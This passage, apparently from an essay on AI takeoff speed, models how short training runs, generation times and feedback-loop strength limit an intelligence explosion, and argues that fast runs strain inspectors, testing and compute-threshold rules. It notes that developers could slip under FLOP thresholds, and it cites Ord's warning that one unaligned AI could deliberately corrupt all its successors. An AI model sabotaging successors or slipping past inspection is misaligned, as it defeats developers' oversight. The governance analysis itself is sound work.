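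Developers may also need time to produce better training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that once AI exceeds human ability, it can no longer learn from better human examples and has to create its own. It predicts that this will slow a takeoff without stopping it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. But reinforcement learning also takes time if the tasks take long to complete.

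A limit on parallel training would have a similar effect, because extra chips would eventually stop shortening the run.

If a developer trains models one after another on the same chips, each for the best length of 1/g, each model has e (about 2.7) times the effective compute of the one before. With faster but steady progress, models come out more often, but the gain from one to the next stays the same. If runs are already at their minimum length, faster progress increases the gain from one model to the next, while the interval between models stays the same. The table compares the two cases for a minimum run length of 30 days.

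| Software doubling time | Best run length | Actual run length | Gain from one model to the next | Share of the best effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 44 days | 44 days | 2.7x | 100% |
| 2 weeks | 20 days | 30 days | 4.4x | 91% |
| 1 week | 10 days | 30 days | 20x | 41% |
| 3 days | 4 days | 30 days | 1,000x | 2% |

The developer could reduce these jumps by overlapping its runs. It might start a 30-day run every ten days, using a third of its chips for each. A new model would then appear every ten days, but each would get only a third of the training compute. Improvements that need no retraining would also fill some of the gap between models.

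### The fastest possible takeoff with a fixed cycle

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that many models of AI takeoff overlook the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. If every generation takes at least two months, at most six fit into a year. Each may be far more capable than the last, but capability is still finite after a finite number of finite improvements. It can reach infinity by a particular date, as in Davidson's spreadsheets, only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

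For example, if the first generation takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into 20 months. Capability would then grow without limit within that time, even if each generation added only a fixed amount. A minimum generation time prevents this, because only finitely many generations can then fit into 20 months.

Progress could still be extremely fast. Ord describes growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity at a finite date. One example is doubly exponential growth, in which the logarithm of capability grows exponentially. If the total gain in efficiency squared every two months, a tenfold gain would become a 10¹⁶-fold gain after eight months, which is the upper end of Davidson and Houlden's range for the limits of software. It would then make little practical difference whether growth was on course to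 reach infinity at a finite date.

Growth that fast would require a very strong feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop's strength with a reproduction number, R, which compares how much a small gain in capability speeds up research with how much harder further progress becomes. If R is above 1, the effect of a small gain grows over successive development cycles. R plays the same role as r in Davidson and Houlden's model.

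The delay τ in Burtsev's model is the whole time between a gain in capability and the faster research that results from it, including training and testing. It doesn't affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how quickly the effect can grow. However fast the research becomes, the growth rate can't exceed

ln(R) / τ.

The effect of a small improvement can therefore multiply by at most R in each period τ. If R is 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r, and the delay is three months, the effect can grow by at most 1.2⁴, or 2.1x, in a year. If the delay is one month, the maximum is 1.2¹², or 8.9x. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so steady growth at this rate would be doubly exponential.

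This limit applies to small changes while R and τ stay roughly constant, and it does not cover the initial jump in pace from automation. Under those conditions, it supports Davidson's conclusion that retraining slows an acceleration without preventing it. If the rest of the cycle still takes three months, faster research adds less and less to the acceleration.

Burtsev also models several organisations that learn from one another. Improvements can spread between them and reinforce each other even if R is below 1 at each organisation alone. A long testing period at one laboratory would therefore slow its own loop but might have little effect on the industry if improvements spread quickly among the others.

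### Inspecting shorter runs

Outside inspectors who examined a checkpoint every week could see about eight during a two-month run, but only one or two during a ten-day run. If they needed a week to interpret each result, a ten-day run could be almost over before they could recommend stopping it. They would also have more runs to inspect, because a cluster that now completes six a year would complete 36.

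Testing could fall behind as well. If tests take 30 days and a new model finishes every ten, three newer models are ready by the time the first one's results arrive. If software efficiency doubles every week, the newest model uses algorithms about 20 times as efficient as the tested model's. Automated monitoring could keep up better, but if AI systems do it, someone has to check that they are reliable too. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its developers, could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

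Rules based on training compute would become less reliable. On the same chips, a ten-day run uses a sixth as many FLOP as a two-month run. A developer that shortened its runs could fall below a fixed FLOP threshold while its models became more capable, because better algorithms would more than make up for the reduced compute. Inspectors could still look for large clusters, but they couldn't rely on a run lasting long enough to attract attention.

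Ord considers several restrictions, including speed limits on capability gains per month and compulsory pauses at certain capability levels. A monthly limit has an advantage over a per-model limit, which a developer could satisfy by releasing small improvements very often. But a monthly limit requires a measure of capability that inspectors can apply quickly to each new model. Ord also worries that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A minimum run length without a limit on capability gains could make this worse by making each jump larger.

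A longer run gives inspectors more time, and the developer gives up less effective compute than if it spent the same time testing afterwards. Suppose software efficiency doubles every week and a developer has 30 days between the start of training and release. It can train for ten days and test for 20, or train for all 30 while inspectors examine checkpoints. The second option gives the model three times as much training compute with the same algorithms. Inspectors might still miss abilities that appear only near the end, so they would need to test the finished model too. Each week of that final testing would halve the model's effective compute relative to a rival's model released without the delay.
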